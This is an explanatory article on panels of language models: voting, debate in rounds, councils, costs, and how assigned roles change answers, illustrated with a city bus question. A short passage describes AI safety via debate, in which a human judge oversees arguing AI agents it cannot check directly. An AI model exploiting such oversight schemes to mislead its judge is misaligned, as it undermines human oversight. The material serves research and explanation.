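# Panels of language models with assigned frames: how they work and how they fail

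## What it means to put several models to one question

A panel of language models is a set of separate model runs that all receive the same question or document. Whoever sets up the panel usually gives each run a different standpoint, and then compares the answers, has the runs debate one another, or has another model merge the answers into one text.

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing until it predicts well what comes next, then trains it further so that its continuations work as answers. The user supplies a prompt, which consists of the question, any attached document, and any instructions on how to reply. The model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the software draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Because of this drawing, called sampling, one model can give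 different answers to the same prompt, so a person can build a panel from a single model by running it several times.

Users have long been able to make a model's output more or less random through a setting called temperature, but some newer models no longer allow this. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. According to LiteLLM, a similar tool, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any value but the default. With these models, users who want more variety than they get from rerunning the same prompt have to change the prompt or add another model.

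Two models may still be similar if they belong to the same model family, a group of models that one developer builds with related data and methods. Anthropic, for instance, currently offers Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Researchers who want variety therefore tend to use models from different companies. *ReviewMap* (2026), which uses models to label the comments in peer reviews, ran three models, one each from Alibaba, Google and NVIDIA, three times each. One vote settled the differences among each model's three runs, and a second vote settled the differences between the models. Keeping the two votes separate lets a researcher see how much disagreement comes from random variation between runs and how much from the choice of model.

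### A city and its buses

Suppose a city asks a panel of language models whether to replace its buses with on-demand vans, which passengers book and which follow no fixed route. The question includes a forecast that ridership will fall by 30%. The panel has three members, each a separate model run with its own prompt and history. One reads the question as the city's budget officer, one as a disabled passenger and one as a transport engineer. Each member's assigned standpoint is its frame, and none of these three frames requires a member to doubt the forecast.

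The budget officer might answer yes, because a half-empty bus costs nearly as much to run as a full one. The disabled passenger might answer no, unless every van can carry a wheelchair and people can book by telephone. The engineer might keep buses on the main roads and send vans to the outskirts. These answers are the members' positions. A member can write that the budget officer makes an excellent point and still answer no, so the tone of an exchange is a poor guide to the members' positions.

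Spread is how far apart the members' positions are. If each member names a number, such as the share of routes to convert, variance measures the spread. If they choose among separate options, the simplest measure is concentration, the share of members who choose the most popular option. Entropy uses the shares for all the options. For a panel of three, it is zero when all the members choose the same option and log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, when each chooses a different one.

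The answers then go to a judge or a summariser. A judge is a model or a person that rates the answers or picks between them, and a summariser is a model that merges them into one text. In the bus case, the judge could be a city councillor with only an hour and no training in transport.

### Three purposes

People set up panels for three quite different reasons. The same software serves all of them, which is why they are easy to confuse.

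Sometimes the question has a correct answer and the panel is there to find it. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, count an answer as correct if people can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. One such question is how much the city's buses cost per passenger last year. The classic argument for asking several advisers is Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. If each voter is right more often than not, and the voters err independently, the majority becomes more reliable as voters join. The panel's members should converge, since only one answer is correct. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had copies of one model read one another's answers and revise, and found that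 they almost always settled on a single, more accurate answer. But agreement doesn't prove that an answer is correct, because members can share a mistake or lose facts while reaching agreement. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), which tracks how many facts survive a discussion between models, concludes that consensus is an unreliable proxy for the quality of the deliberation.

Disagreement also does not prove that such a panel has failed. Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculates what a user sees when independent, competent advisers vote. If fifteen advisers are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right in about 95% of cases, but all fifteen agree in fewer than 1%. With *n* advisers of accuracy *p*, the chance of unanimity shrinks roughly as *p*ⁿ and the chance of a wrong majority roughly as (2√(*p*(1 − *p*)))ⁿ. The two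 rates are equal at *p* = 0.8, the crossing point Fujie gives. Below that accuracy, and with enough advisers, visible dissent is more likely than a correct majority. A user who distrusts every split vote will therefore reject many correct answers.

Reasonable people will disagree about whether the city should give up its buses even when they know all the costs, because they weigh cost, access and reliability differently. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. They call the set of all reasonable answers the Overton window, after the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. A panel can try to map that set. One model can do some of this alone, since *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points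 out that long conversational answers typically offer a few varied perspectives. In a panel, each member has to carry one standpoint through to a conclusion.

When a panel is meant to map the range of positions, agreement among its members can be a failure. *Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) ran panels on child welfare and housing policy and uses the term "artificial consensus" for cases where members choose the same option whatever values their prompts assign. The problem is hard to spot because agreement looks desirable. But if all three members of the bus panel reject the vans because no fleet of vans could carry the morning school traffic, their agreement is a useful finding. Disagreement isn't valuable in itself either. Sorensen and colleagues warn of false balance, in which a system presents a weak view as equal to a strong one, and suggest stating how much support each answer has.

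A panel can also help a judge who cannot check the answer alone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes two AI agents that take turns making short statements to a human, who then decides which of them gave the most useful true information. Each agent tries only to win. In one example, the agents debate where the human should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the human's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The human only has to judge the last point in one line of argument, not survey every destination. Similarly, a beginner at the board game Go cannot tell whether a champion's move is good, but can watch two champions play on from it and count the score.

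This depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as a matter for experiment. The councillor who cannot follow a 200-page cost model can still check the one line where a hostile debater says the drivers' wages are missing. The debaters don't need to agree, and if they politely concede to each other, they will never show the councillor that line.

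### Five kinds of frame

Frames differ in what they fix in advance. The table lists five kinds, each with an example prompt for the bus question.

| Kind of frame | What it settles | Sample prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational role | Whose duties and interests to read from | "You are the city's budget officer. Should the city adopt this proposal?" |
| Value priority | What makes one option better than another | "Put safety, stability and proven methods first. Rank the options by how well they serve these." |
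| Interpretive theory | Which features of a text count | "Read the city's transport ordinance as a legal formalist: decide from its wording alone, whatever the consequences." |
| Assigned side | The conclusion | "Argue that the city should keep its buses. Answer the other side's points and give your reasons." |
| Method | The procedure | "Look only for counterexamples: a passenger, a district or an hour for which the vans would fail." |

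A role is the loosest of these instructions, because the model has to fill in what a budget officer knows and wants. But roles also help the reader. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a system offering several views should tie each to a role instead of listing anonymous alternatives, and that role prompts can carry an institution's position into the answer. The disabled passenger holds no office, but the frame works the same way. It also carries a risk, since a wheelchair user and a blind commuter may want opposite things from a van. Sorensen and colleagues note that a broadly defined attribute can hide differences among the people it is meant to represent.

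A value priority is less ambiguous than a role. In Sela's panels, each evaluating member received the name of a value, a plain-language definition and an instruction to rank the options by that value. The sample prompt above borrows from the definition of "Security Focus". If a member given that value picks the most daring option, a reader can see that something has gone wrong. An error by a member playing a budget officer would be harder to identify, because budget officers disagree among themselves.

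Interpretive theories come from law and the humanities, where scholars have long accepted that a text can have several valid readings. *Computational hermeneutics* (Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) explains that the possible links between a text and a reader's background are too many to go through, and that a feminist or post-colonial reading makes the task manageable by limiting beforehand which features to consider. A feminist reading of the bus proposal might start with trips that commuter statistics tend to miss, such as a midday journey with a child and a pushchair. The legal formalist would ignore these trips unless the ordinance mentioned them.

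An assigned side must be interpreted most carefully, because the prompt sets the member's position in advance. If one member must argue for the buses and another for the vans, the panel will split perfectly, but the split is no evidence of how contested the question is. Readers can still learn from the quality of the arguments. A method frame leaves both values and conclusion open. A member told to look for counterexamples may end up favouring the vans after finding only trivial ones, and the same prompt would work equally well on a mathematical proof.

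### Origins

Debate between models began as an oversight proposal by Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, who wanted to train systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. That work has continued. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) fixed a weakness in the original theory, which required an honest debater to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) came out of a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute. In May 2023 two groups used debate for a different purpose, to get better answers from existing models. With three copies of a ChatGPT model and two rounds of exchange, Du and colleagues raised accuracy on arithmetic problems from 67.0% for a single copy to 81.8%. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large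 Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, had noticed that a model asked to reflect on its own answer tends to stick with it, so they assigned one member the affirmative side and another the negative, with a model as judge. On 200 arithmetic questions with a tempting wrong answer, this raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo from 26% to 37%. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies, 14 from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025, though their search ended that July. They found no accepted definition of debate between models and no agreement on whether the debaters have to reach a consensus.

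The word "council" was in use by June 2024, when *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024) had 20 models rank one another's responses to interpersonal conflicts. It became popular after November 2025, when Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, posted a weekend project named llm-council. According to the description quoted in Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025), several companies' models answer a query, then review and rank one another's work, and a "Chairman" model writes the final response. Karpathy used it to read books. According to VentureBeat, the models consistently rated GPT-5.1 the most insightful, while Karpathy found it too wordy and preferred Gemini. A book chapter allows more than one good reading, so a procedure that ends in a single answer suits it less well than it suits an arithmetic problem. Companies adopted the idea within months. Perplexity's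 Model Council, which Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026) reported in February, sends a question to three models and has a separate one combine the results. Microsoft's Council, described in gauravanand's *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (2026), shows complete reports from an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model side by side, with a summary of where they agree and diverge. Researchers have used the design too. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) adapted Karpathy's code for clinical cases, and in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) a council of three models grades students' oral exams.

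## How panels are run: parallel answers, debate in rounds and councils

Ways of running a panel differ mainly in what members may read before they answer. Every member reads the question, the attached document and its own frame. In some panels, members also read what the others have written, then revise their own answers or merge or rank the others' answers. Each extra reading costs money. When a question has a correct answer, researchers can check whether the extra reading improves accuracy, and nearly all measurements so far come from such questions.

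### Parallel answers and a vote

The software sends the question to all the members at once. No member sees another's answer, and a short program counts the results. If the members choose from a list or give a number, the most common answer wins, even with less than half of the votes. When the members are copies of one model with one prompt, researchers call the procedure self-consistency, or repeated sampling. It is a hard baseline for more elaborate methods to beat. According to *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), self-consistency improved results by 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, in the 2023 paper that proposed it.

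Voting works by magnifying a small lead. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that if the right answer is the most likely of *K* options, a large enough vote will almost certainly choose it, even when each member is usually wrong. Their guarantee applies only above *K*/Δ² members, where Δ is the gap in probability between the right answer and the runner-up. With four options and a gap of ten percentage points, that means more than 400 members. The bound is cautious, and smaller panels often do well. But if a wrong answer is the most likely, adding members makes the panel more likely to choose it.

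Written reports are harder to count. *The Star Chamber*, a code-review tool that its developer presented on Mozilla.ai's blog in 2026, handles this with a standard form. Models from three companies review the same code and give the location, category, severity and a suggested fix for each complaint. The program groups complaints by location and category, then sorts them by how many models raised them. The developer found that unanimous complaints were almost always worth fixing, but that the most valuable complaint sometimes came from a single model and would have been discarded in a plain vote. The bus panel could use the same form, with each objection tied to a paragraph of the proposal.

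### Debate in rounds

In a debate, members read one another's answers and then answer again. Du and colleagues collected the first answers, pasted the others' answers into each member's next prompt, and asked for an updated answer that used them as additional advice. With N members and R rounds after the first answers, the procedure takes a few lines:

```
for each member i:
    answer[i] = ask(member i, frame[i], question)

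repeat R times:
    old = copy of answer
    for each member i:
        answer[i] = ask(member i, frame[i], question,
                        own answer old[i], all other old answers)

result = ask(summariser, question, answer)
```

The program copies the old answers before any member revises, so all members reply to the same set. Without the copy, each member would read the revisions of those before it, and the order would affect the result. Motger and colleagues found 151 distinct debate procedures in 141 studies. Members replied simultaneously in 47.0% of the procedures and in sequence in 42.4%. The review warns that early replies can anchor later ones and that few studies control the order.

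In one of Du and colleagues' transcripts, debate corrects a member's wrong answer. Two members are asked how many gems are in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first makes an algebra error and answers 225, while the second finds 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and answers 595. After reading the second member's answer, the first accepts the 140 rubies but miscounts the emeralds again and answers 560. It reaches 595 a round later. Du and colleagues also found debates in which every member began with a wrong answer and the panel ended with the right one, which a vote over the first answers could not have produced.

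Prompts that made members more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers, though the gains stopped after about four rounds. With many members, the pasted answers grow long, so Du and colleagues had a model summarise them before each round, which improved the results. In Motger and colleagues' count, members received summaries of one another's messages in only 10.6% of procedures and the messages word for word in 86.1%.

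In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang and colleagues gave the members opposite sides and had a judge follow the debate and give the final answer. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) puts the limit at five rounds. Liang and colleagues found that debate worked well only if it could stop early and the members opposed each other moderately. They also found that a model may judge unfairly when the debaters run on different models. With these precautions, debate can help a weak model considerably. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 with debate outperformed GPT-4 without it on one challenging benchmark.

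### Merging in layers, and councils with a chair

In layered merging, models combine each other's answers instead of rebutting them. Several models first answer the question independently. Each model in the next layer receives all of those answers and writes a new, combined one, and after the last layer a single model merges the remaining answers. The best-known version is Mixture-of-Agents, which Wang, Wang and colleagues published in 2024 and which usually combines different models. A year later, Li, Lin and colleagues examined whether mixing models helped, using a variant called Self-MoA in which all the answers come from repeatedly sampling one strong model. Qian (2026) reports in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* that Self-MoA can outperform a mixture, probably because weaker models lower the quality of the answers being merged and the merging model cannot always tell which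 parts to leave out.

In a council, the members rank one another's answers before a chair merges them. The software first replaces the names on the answers with the labels A, B, C and D. After the ranking, the chair, which is one more model call, writes the merged answer from the question, the members' answers and the rankings. The members never revise their own answers.

*The Star Chamber* argues that panel members' comments should be anonymous, because a model that reads "Claude said X" may agree or disagree with Claude instead of weighing X. The tool's optional debate mode therefore passes on the comments without names. The argument is plausible, but *The Star Chamber* offers no comparison with signed comments.

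When the members have different frames, averaging their rankings can also hide how badly an answer serves one of them. If a bus driver joins the city's panel, and three members rank one answer first while the disabled passenger ranks it fourth and last, its average rank is 1.75. An answer that the passenger ranks first and everyone else ranks second has the same average, although it serves nobody badly. A chair who sees only the averages cannot tell these two answers apart.

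### What each procedure costs

The table shows the number of model calls for a panel of N members. Calls within one step can run at the same time, so the number of steps determines how long the user waits.

| Procedure | Calls | With four members | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel answers with a vote | N | 4 | 1 |
| Debate with R rounds and one summary | N(R + 1) + 1 | 13 for two rounds | 4 |
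| Layered merging with L layers and a final merger | NL + 1 | 9 for two layers | 3 |
| Council with ranking and a chair | 2N + 1 | 9 | 3 |

A debate between two opposed sides, with a judge that reads after every round, takes three model calls per round, or 15 for five rounds.

The number of calls is only a rough guide to cost, because companies charge by the token, a word or word fragment that the model reads or writes, and debaters read a lot. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many single answers a debate's tokens would buy. Leaving out the summary, the number for N members and R rounds is N(R + 1) + RN(N − 1)*r*, where *r* is the share of a single answer's tokens, including the prompt, that the model writes. For four members and two rounds this comes to 12 + 24*r*. If the prompt is as long as the answer, *r* is one half and the debate costs as much as 24 single answers,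 or 36 if the members reread the whole transcript each time instead of only the latest round. With a 200-page cost model attached, *r* is close to zero and the debate costs about as much as 12 answers, because almost the whole bill is for rereading the document.

So a fair comparison for a four-member debate over a short question is a vote among 24 answers. Most early studies instead compared debate with a single answer, or with one answer per member.

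### Why a debate can leave accuracy where it was

Choi and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of debate in which talking does not help on average. Each member keeps a count for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. A member with counts (3, 1), where the first count is for the right answer, has a belief of 0.75 in the right answer. It picks its answer at random, with probabilities equal to its beliefs. When it reads a peer's answer, it adds one to the count for that answer.

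Suppose this member reads one peer who holds the same belief. With probability 0.75 the peer gives the right answer, the counts become (4, 1), and the member's belief rises to 0.8. With probability 0.25 the peer gives the wrong answer, the counts become (3, 2), and the belief falls to 0.6. The average belief after reading the peer is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75, the same as before.

The general proof uses the same calculation. If a member's counts add up to *S*, its belief is *p*, and it reads *n* answers from peers with the same belief, then *np* of those answers are right on average. The expected new belief is (*pS* + *np*)/(*S* + *n*), which equals *p*. Mathematicians call a process a martingale when its expected next value always equals its present one, as with a gambler's money in a fair game. Individual debates move beliefs towards the truth or away from it, but these movements cancel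 out on average.

The theorem is about a single member's accuracy, but the model also implies that debate can make the majority vote less accurate. If five members all hold (3, 1), the majority of their answers is right 89.6% of the time before any debate. After everyone reads all five answers, updates and answers again, each member is still right 75% of the time, but the majority is right only 86.7% of the time. This is because the members' errors were independent before the debate, whereas now an unlucky set of first answers misleads all five together.

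How much this proves about real debates depends on its assumptions. Choi and colleagues assume that a member's belief equals the average belief of those it reads. That holds for identical copies that all read one another, but it can fail when members see only their neighbours or run on different models. On average, a member improves when it reads stronger peers and gets worse when it reads weaker ones.

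A more important assumption is that members respond only to how many peers give each answer, not to the quality of their arguments. In the gem problem, however, the confused member checked that 175 − 35 is 140 and kept that step. If members can recognise a better argument more often than a worse one misleads them, the movements no longer cancel.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out when this is enough. If a round of debate corrects a wrong answer with probability *a* and spoils a right one with probability *b*, a member with accuracy *p* gains (1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*, which is positive only when *p* is below *a*/(*a* + *b*). When debate corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, that threshold is 80%. A member that starts at 60% rises to 65% after one round, while one that starts at 90% falls to 87.5%. Debate can therefore make even members who argue well less accurate on questions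 they mostly get right.

Choi and colleagues compared their theory with real debates among five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Over five rounds, the members' average accuracy stayed at 80.2% on medical questions and slipped from 79.0% to 78.7% on choosing the most likely continuation of a text. On formal logic, it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. With Llama 3.1-8B, another small model, accuracy on arithmetic rose from 63.4% to 69.8% after one exchange. The martingale describes the medical and text-continuation results fairly well, but the logic and arithmetic results poorly.

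They also tested how much a bias towards the truth would help. In one experiment the software, which had access to the solutions, stopped members from abandoning a right answer. After five rounds this raised the Qwen panel's accuracy on formal logic from 50.0% to 68.3%. Nobody can do this when the answer is unknown, so they tried having members keep any answer that matched the majority's. At two rounds, this raised the average over all seven benchmarks from 73.3% to 76.3%, slightly below the 76.9% that a vote achieved without debate.

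### Debate against repeated sampling

Du and colleagues found that debate beat a vote by 81.8% to 69.0% on arithmetic and by 85.0% to 81.0% on GSM8K. But the vote used only three answers, so it took at most half as many model calls as the debate. The result also depends on how a program extracts the final answers. When Choi and colleagues used Du and colleagues' method to extract answers from the text on GSM8K, debate beat the vote by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told panel members to put the final answer in a fixed format, the vote won by 94.0% to 88.7%. Part of debate's early advantage may therefore have come from software that failed to find correct answers.

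In Choi and colleagues' main comparison, five members faced seven benchmarks. These are the averages:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote over the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

With Qwen, the vote beat two rounds of debate only because of arithmetic, where it scored 99% against 76%. On the other six benchmarks combined, both methods scored about 73%. With Llama, the vote stayed ahead even without arithmetic. With both models, a variant in which one central member merged everyone's responses in each round did worse than a single answer. For GPT-4, tested with three members on four benchmarks, one round of debate and a vote differed by at most one point.

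Comparisons between methods that use different amounts of compute can still be informative. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that the result is conclusive when the method using less compute does at least as well, whereas a win for the method using more may only reflect the extra compute. This helps in interpreting two earlier studies, neither of which equalised compute. Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues reported in 2024 that debate did no better than advanced methods for a single model and depended heavily on its settings. Zhang, Cui and colleagues objected in 2025 that new debate methods were often compared only with a single direct answer. In the results that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi extracted from the two studies, debate did better than repeated sampling in 21% and 19% of comparisons, respectively.

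*PACE* combines these two studies with seven others. A panel beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them the lead disappeared when the panel was compared with a vote over several samples. On average, the panels trailed sampled or budget-matched baselines by 4.2 percentage points. However, six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits, so that average is weak evidence about debate in general.

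Controlled tests that give debate and voting the same computing budget mostly find no clear difference between them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran five copies of Llama 3.1-8B for three rounds on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Debate scored 56.7%, and a vote with the same token budget scored about 58.1%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points against debate to 3.5 in its favour, which excludes a large benefit but not a small one. Layered merging scored 7.2 points below the vote. After debate, the panel was unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Independent answers are therefore the better choice for users who treat unanimity as a sign of reliability.

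*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports a similar result with a pool of 23 models. Three members debating over three rounds did no better than nine independent answers on mathematics, GSM8K or general knowledge. Almost all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange, which raised accuracy from 84.6% to 87.2%. Accuracy then stayed flat through the fifth round. Debate can still change many individual answers when average accuracy barely moves. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* found that debate corrected many answers but spoiled many others, so it finished only slightly ahead of voting. If someone could predict which questions debate would help, it might be worth using on those.

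Debate and repeated sampling would be expected to perform about equally when all members receive the same prompt. The members then have the same evidence, so their messages cannot add information about the answer. Debate can only give them more computation, which repeated sampling also does. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) adds that, within a fixed budget, reading peers' messages uses tokens that a member could spend on its own reasoning. In the paper's model, repeated sampling therefore always does at least as well as debate, unless peers' messages raise the limit on how well a member can do with unlimited reasoning.

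The best evidence that panels sometimes beat repeated sampling at comparable budgets comes from Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026). *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* tested 34 configurations on two reasoning benchmarks at many different budgets. Debate and layered merging kept improving after repeated sampling had stopped, especially on complicated tasks. At the largest budget, 20 times that of a single reasoned answer, the gain over that answer reached 7.1 points. Layered merging was most efficient when it had more answers in parallel than merging steps in sequence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi estimates from the published curves that panels beat sampling by about two points at comparable budgets. Voting is probably the better choice for a budget of five calls, but with fifty there is reason to try debate or layered merging once voting stops improving.

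Debate can do worse than guessing even when the members hold different evidence, which should help because their messages then carry something new. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this too, with 200 four-option problems in which each of five members saw the four facts that favoured a wrong option and only two of the six that favoured the right one. Debate scored 18.2% and a vote among 30 such partly informed answers scored 1.0%, while guessing would have scored 25%. A sham debate, in which members received messages about unrelated problems, scored 24.8%. A single model with all the facts in its prompt scored 92.5%. The members rarely passed on what only they knew, and all five did so on only 6% of the problems. A city with a long file on its buses should therefore give every member the whole file if it fits, rather than divide it among them and rely on them to share what they read.

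Most of these experiments used small models, and the early ones used models that are now years old, so their percentages should not be applied to current systems. A panel still needs to be compared with an alternative that uses the same amount of compute. Written reports can't be put to a vote, so the fair comparison for them is a set of independent answers merged in a single call. If the bus panel's debate produces no better report than that, the city can skip the debate rounds.

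### Do mixed panels do better?

One advantage of a mixed panel over copies of one model is that its members may fail on different questions. Du and colleagues tested a mixed panel on 20 GSM8K problems. ChatGPT alone solved 14, Google's Bard alone solved 11, and a debate between them solved 17. ReConcile, which Chen, Saha and Bansal published in 2024, had different models discuss each question and weighted their final votes by each model's stated confidence.

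The newer evidence is divided. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed panels overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities they started with, against 42.9% for same-model panels, but voting over independent answers still did at least as well on the same budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi paired Llama 3.1-8B with Qwen2.5-7B on 250 questions. The two models were right and wrong on the same questions much less often than two copies of one model, yet voting gained only 0.3 points. Different errors help a vote only if the right answer still gets the most votes, and a weaker partner may differ mainly because it is wrong more often.

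For the same reason, a mixed panel's success is hard to interpret. If a strong model and two weak ones beat three copies of a weak one, the whole gain may come from the strong model rather than the debate. Motger and colleagues raise this concern about mixed panels across the field. A better test compares the mixture with its strongest member, sampled until both use the same amount of compute. Self-MoA is close to such a test for layered merging, and there the single strong model can win. Most debate procedures do not mix models. Motger and colleagues found same-model panels in 81.5% of them and mixed panels in 27.8%, with some using both.

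### How seldom frames are tested

Studies vary only the frames even less often. In 53.6% of the procedures that Motger and colleagues counted, members had different personas, their term for anything a prompt specifies about a member's background, character or stance. Researchers typically fixed these personas at the start instead of testing their effect. A study may report that models prompted as a doctor, a lawyer and an economist together outperform one plain model without running three plain models for comparison. Motger and colleagues find it hard to say from this evidence which kinds of diversity improve a debate. They also cite Liu and colleagues, who found that different personas alone did not reliably produce different reasoning and so gave each member a different method as well.

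The direct comparisons are small. When Du and colleagues told panel members to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician, accuracy on 100 exam questions rose from 71.1% to 74.2%. They give a margin of error of 4.6 points for the first figure, so the gain could be due to chance.

Choi and colleagues tested frames twice, each time with both voting and debate. For GSM8K, the panel was an assistant, a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist and a programmer. Its members averaged 80.5%, against 87.1% for plain copies, but its vote was almost as accurate as the plain copies' vote, at 93.7% against 94.0%. Two rounds of debate among the same five reached only 80.3%. On medical questions, replacing plain copies with a panel that included a doctor and a psychologist raised the accuracy of voting from 79.4% to 82.4% and of two-round debate from 80.5% to 84.2%. The framed panel's debate beat its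 vote by only five questions out of 272.

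## What an assigned frame changes in one model's reading

Du, Choi and their colleagues recorded only whether answers were right when they tested frames. A frame can change a member's answer in ways this misses. These changes are easiest to see in a single member, before it reads anything from the rest of the panel.

Suppose the city runs the same model twice on the bus proposal, once with the budget officer's frame and once with only the question. The framed answer may differ from the plain one in vocabulary and tone, with "capital outlay" instead of "price". It may cite different evidence, such as the maintenance costs instead of the passenger survey. Its reasoning may differ, for example by treating a deficit as grounds for rejecting a plan rather than as one drawback among several. Its position may also change from no to yes.

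Vocabulary and tone change most easily. A role in the prompt makes the words that usually go with that role more probable, which affects almost every sentence the model writes. The position may be only a single word, and it changes only if the frame changes which option the model favors. Suppose an answer in effect gives the vans 6 points for cost and 2 for access, and the buses 4 for cost and 7 for access. With equal weights, the buses win by 11 points to 8. If the frame makes cost count double, the buses still win, by 15 to 14. The vans win only once cost counts more than two and a half times as much as access. Models do not keep such scores, but the example shows how a frame can change the reasoning considerably without changing the position.

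With an assigned side, the position comes first, and the model has to find evidence and reasons to match.

### Richer answers that follow fewer instructions

Ji, Lee and colleagues measured several of these effects separately in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026). They collected real conversations in which users had assigned a role, and wrote a second version of each prompt without the role. They gave both versions to eight models, and a judge model marked all the answers against the same checklists, which did not mention the role. On a sample of 100 pairs, the judge's marks agreed with those of three human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

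The checklists for expert depth measured whether an answer went beyond generic explanation to priorities, trade-offs and awkward cases. With a role, scores rose by 18 to 20% of the scale for the four Qwen3.5 models, 10.5% for Gemini 3 Flash and 7.7% for GPT-5.4, but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3. The judge was also a Qwen model, which casts doubt on the large Qwen gains, but judges from three other companies also found a gain when they marked 200 of the pairs. The gain also remained after adjusting for answer length.

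In one case, a user wanted Python code to detect and prevent sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction pipeline. When the words "as a data scientist" were added, it chose one technique for handling data in which septic patients are rare and another for explaining each alert to clinicians. It also warned that giving a lot of fluid, the standard treatment for sepsis, can make the brain swell in patients with a brain injury. The depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5. The fluid warning is a point expected from a clinician rather than a data scientist, so in this example the role seems to have made the answer more specific in general, including on matters outside data science.

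Ji and colleagues also report that models reproduced a role's manner of speaking more readily than its perspective on the task. They present this as an observation rather than a measurement, because their annotators disagreed about how to score manner.

Roles also made the models worse at following explicit constraints that a program could check, such as an exact number of sentences or a forbidden word. In every model, the share of answers that met all the constraints fell by 17 to 30 percentage points. The drop was larger for constraints on the answer's content than for those on its outer structure. Answers written in a role also contained more specific claims with no support in the conversation. In the largest Qwen model, about a third of these claims were statistics and a quarter were names of people, institutions or other entities. The increase in unsupported claims disappeared after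 an adjustment for length, so it seems to come from longer answers. If the budget officer cites the savings another city made with vans, someone should check that the figure exists.

### Expert roles and correct answers

An expert persona can lower a model's accuracy. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested twelve personas on six open models in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. One question asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, the small model Mistral-7B correctly found that one of the 36 outcomes totals less than 3 and answered 35/36. With a mathematician's persona, it wrongly counted nine such outcomes.

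Expert personas did help models write and extract information from documents, and a "safety monitor" persona raised the rate at which models refused malicious prompts on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona strengthens behavior such as tone, format and refusal, which a model learns when its developer trains it to follow instructions, but interferes with recalling facts it learned earlier. That explains the exam results, but not why scores for reasoning and science questions rose in their test of open-ended answers.

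They also compared personas that matched the task with unrelated ones, a control that most studies leave out. With an ordinary instruction-trained model, the matching expert generally did better. With two models trained on another model's written reasoning, almost any persona raised scores on reasoning, coding and science, and the matching expert had no clear advantage. If such a model does better when prompted as an economist, the improvement may come from the longer prompt rather than the economist persona.

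The results in *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) are less discouraging about experts. Expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference, but irrelevant details in a persona could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points. In *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), the persona of a physically disabled person lowered scores on reasoning tests by 33% on average, compared with an able-bodied persona. The models were early ones, and the figure may not hold today. But the bus panel has a member with this kind of frame, and the city should check that this member still reads the cost table correctly.

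### Thirty-one readers of the same stories

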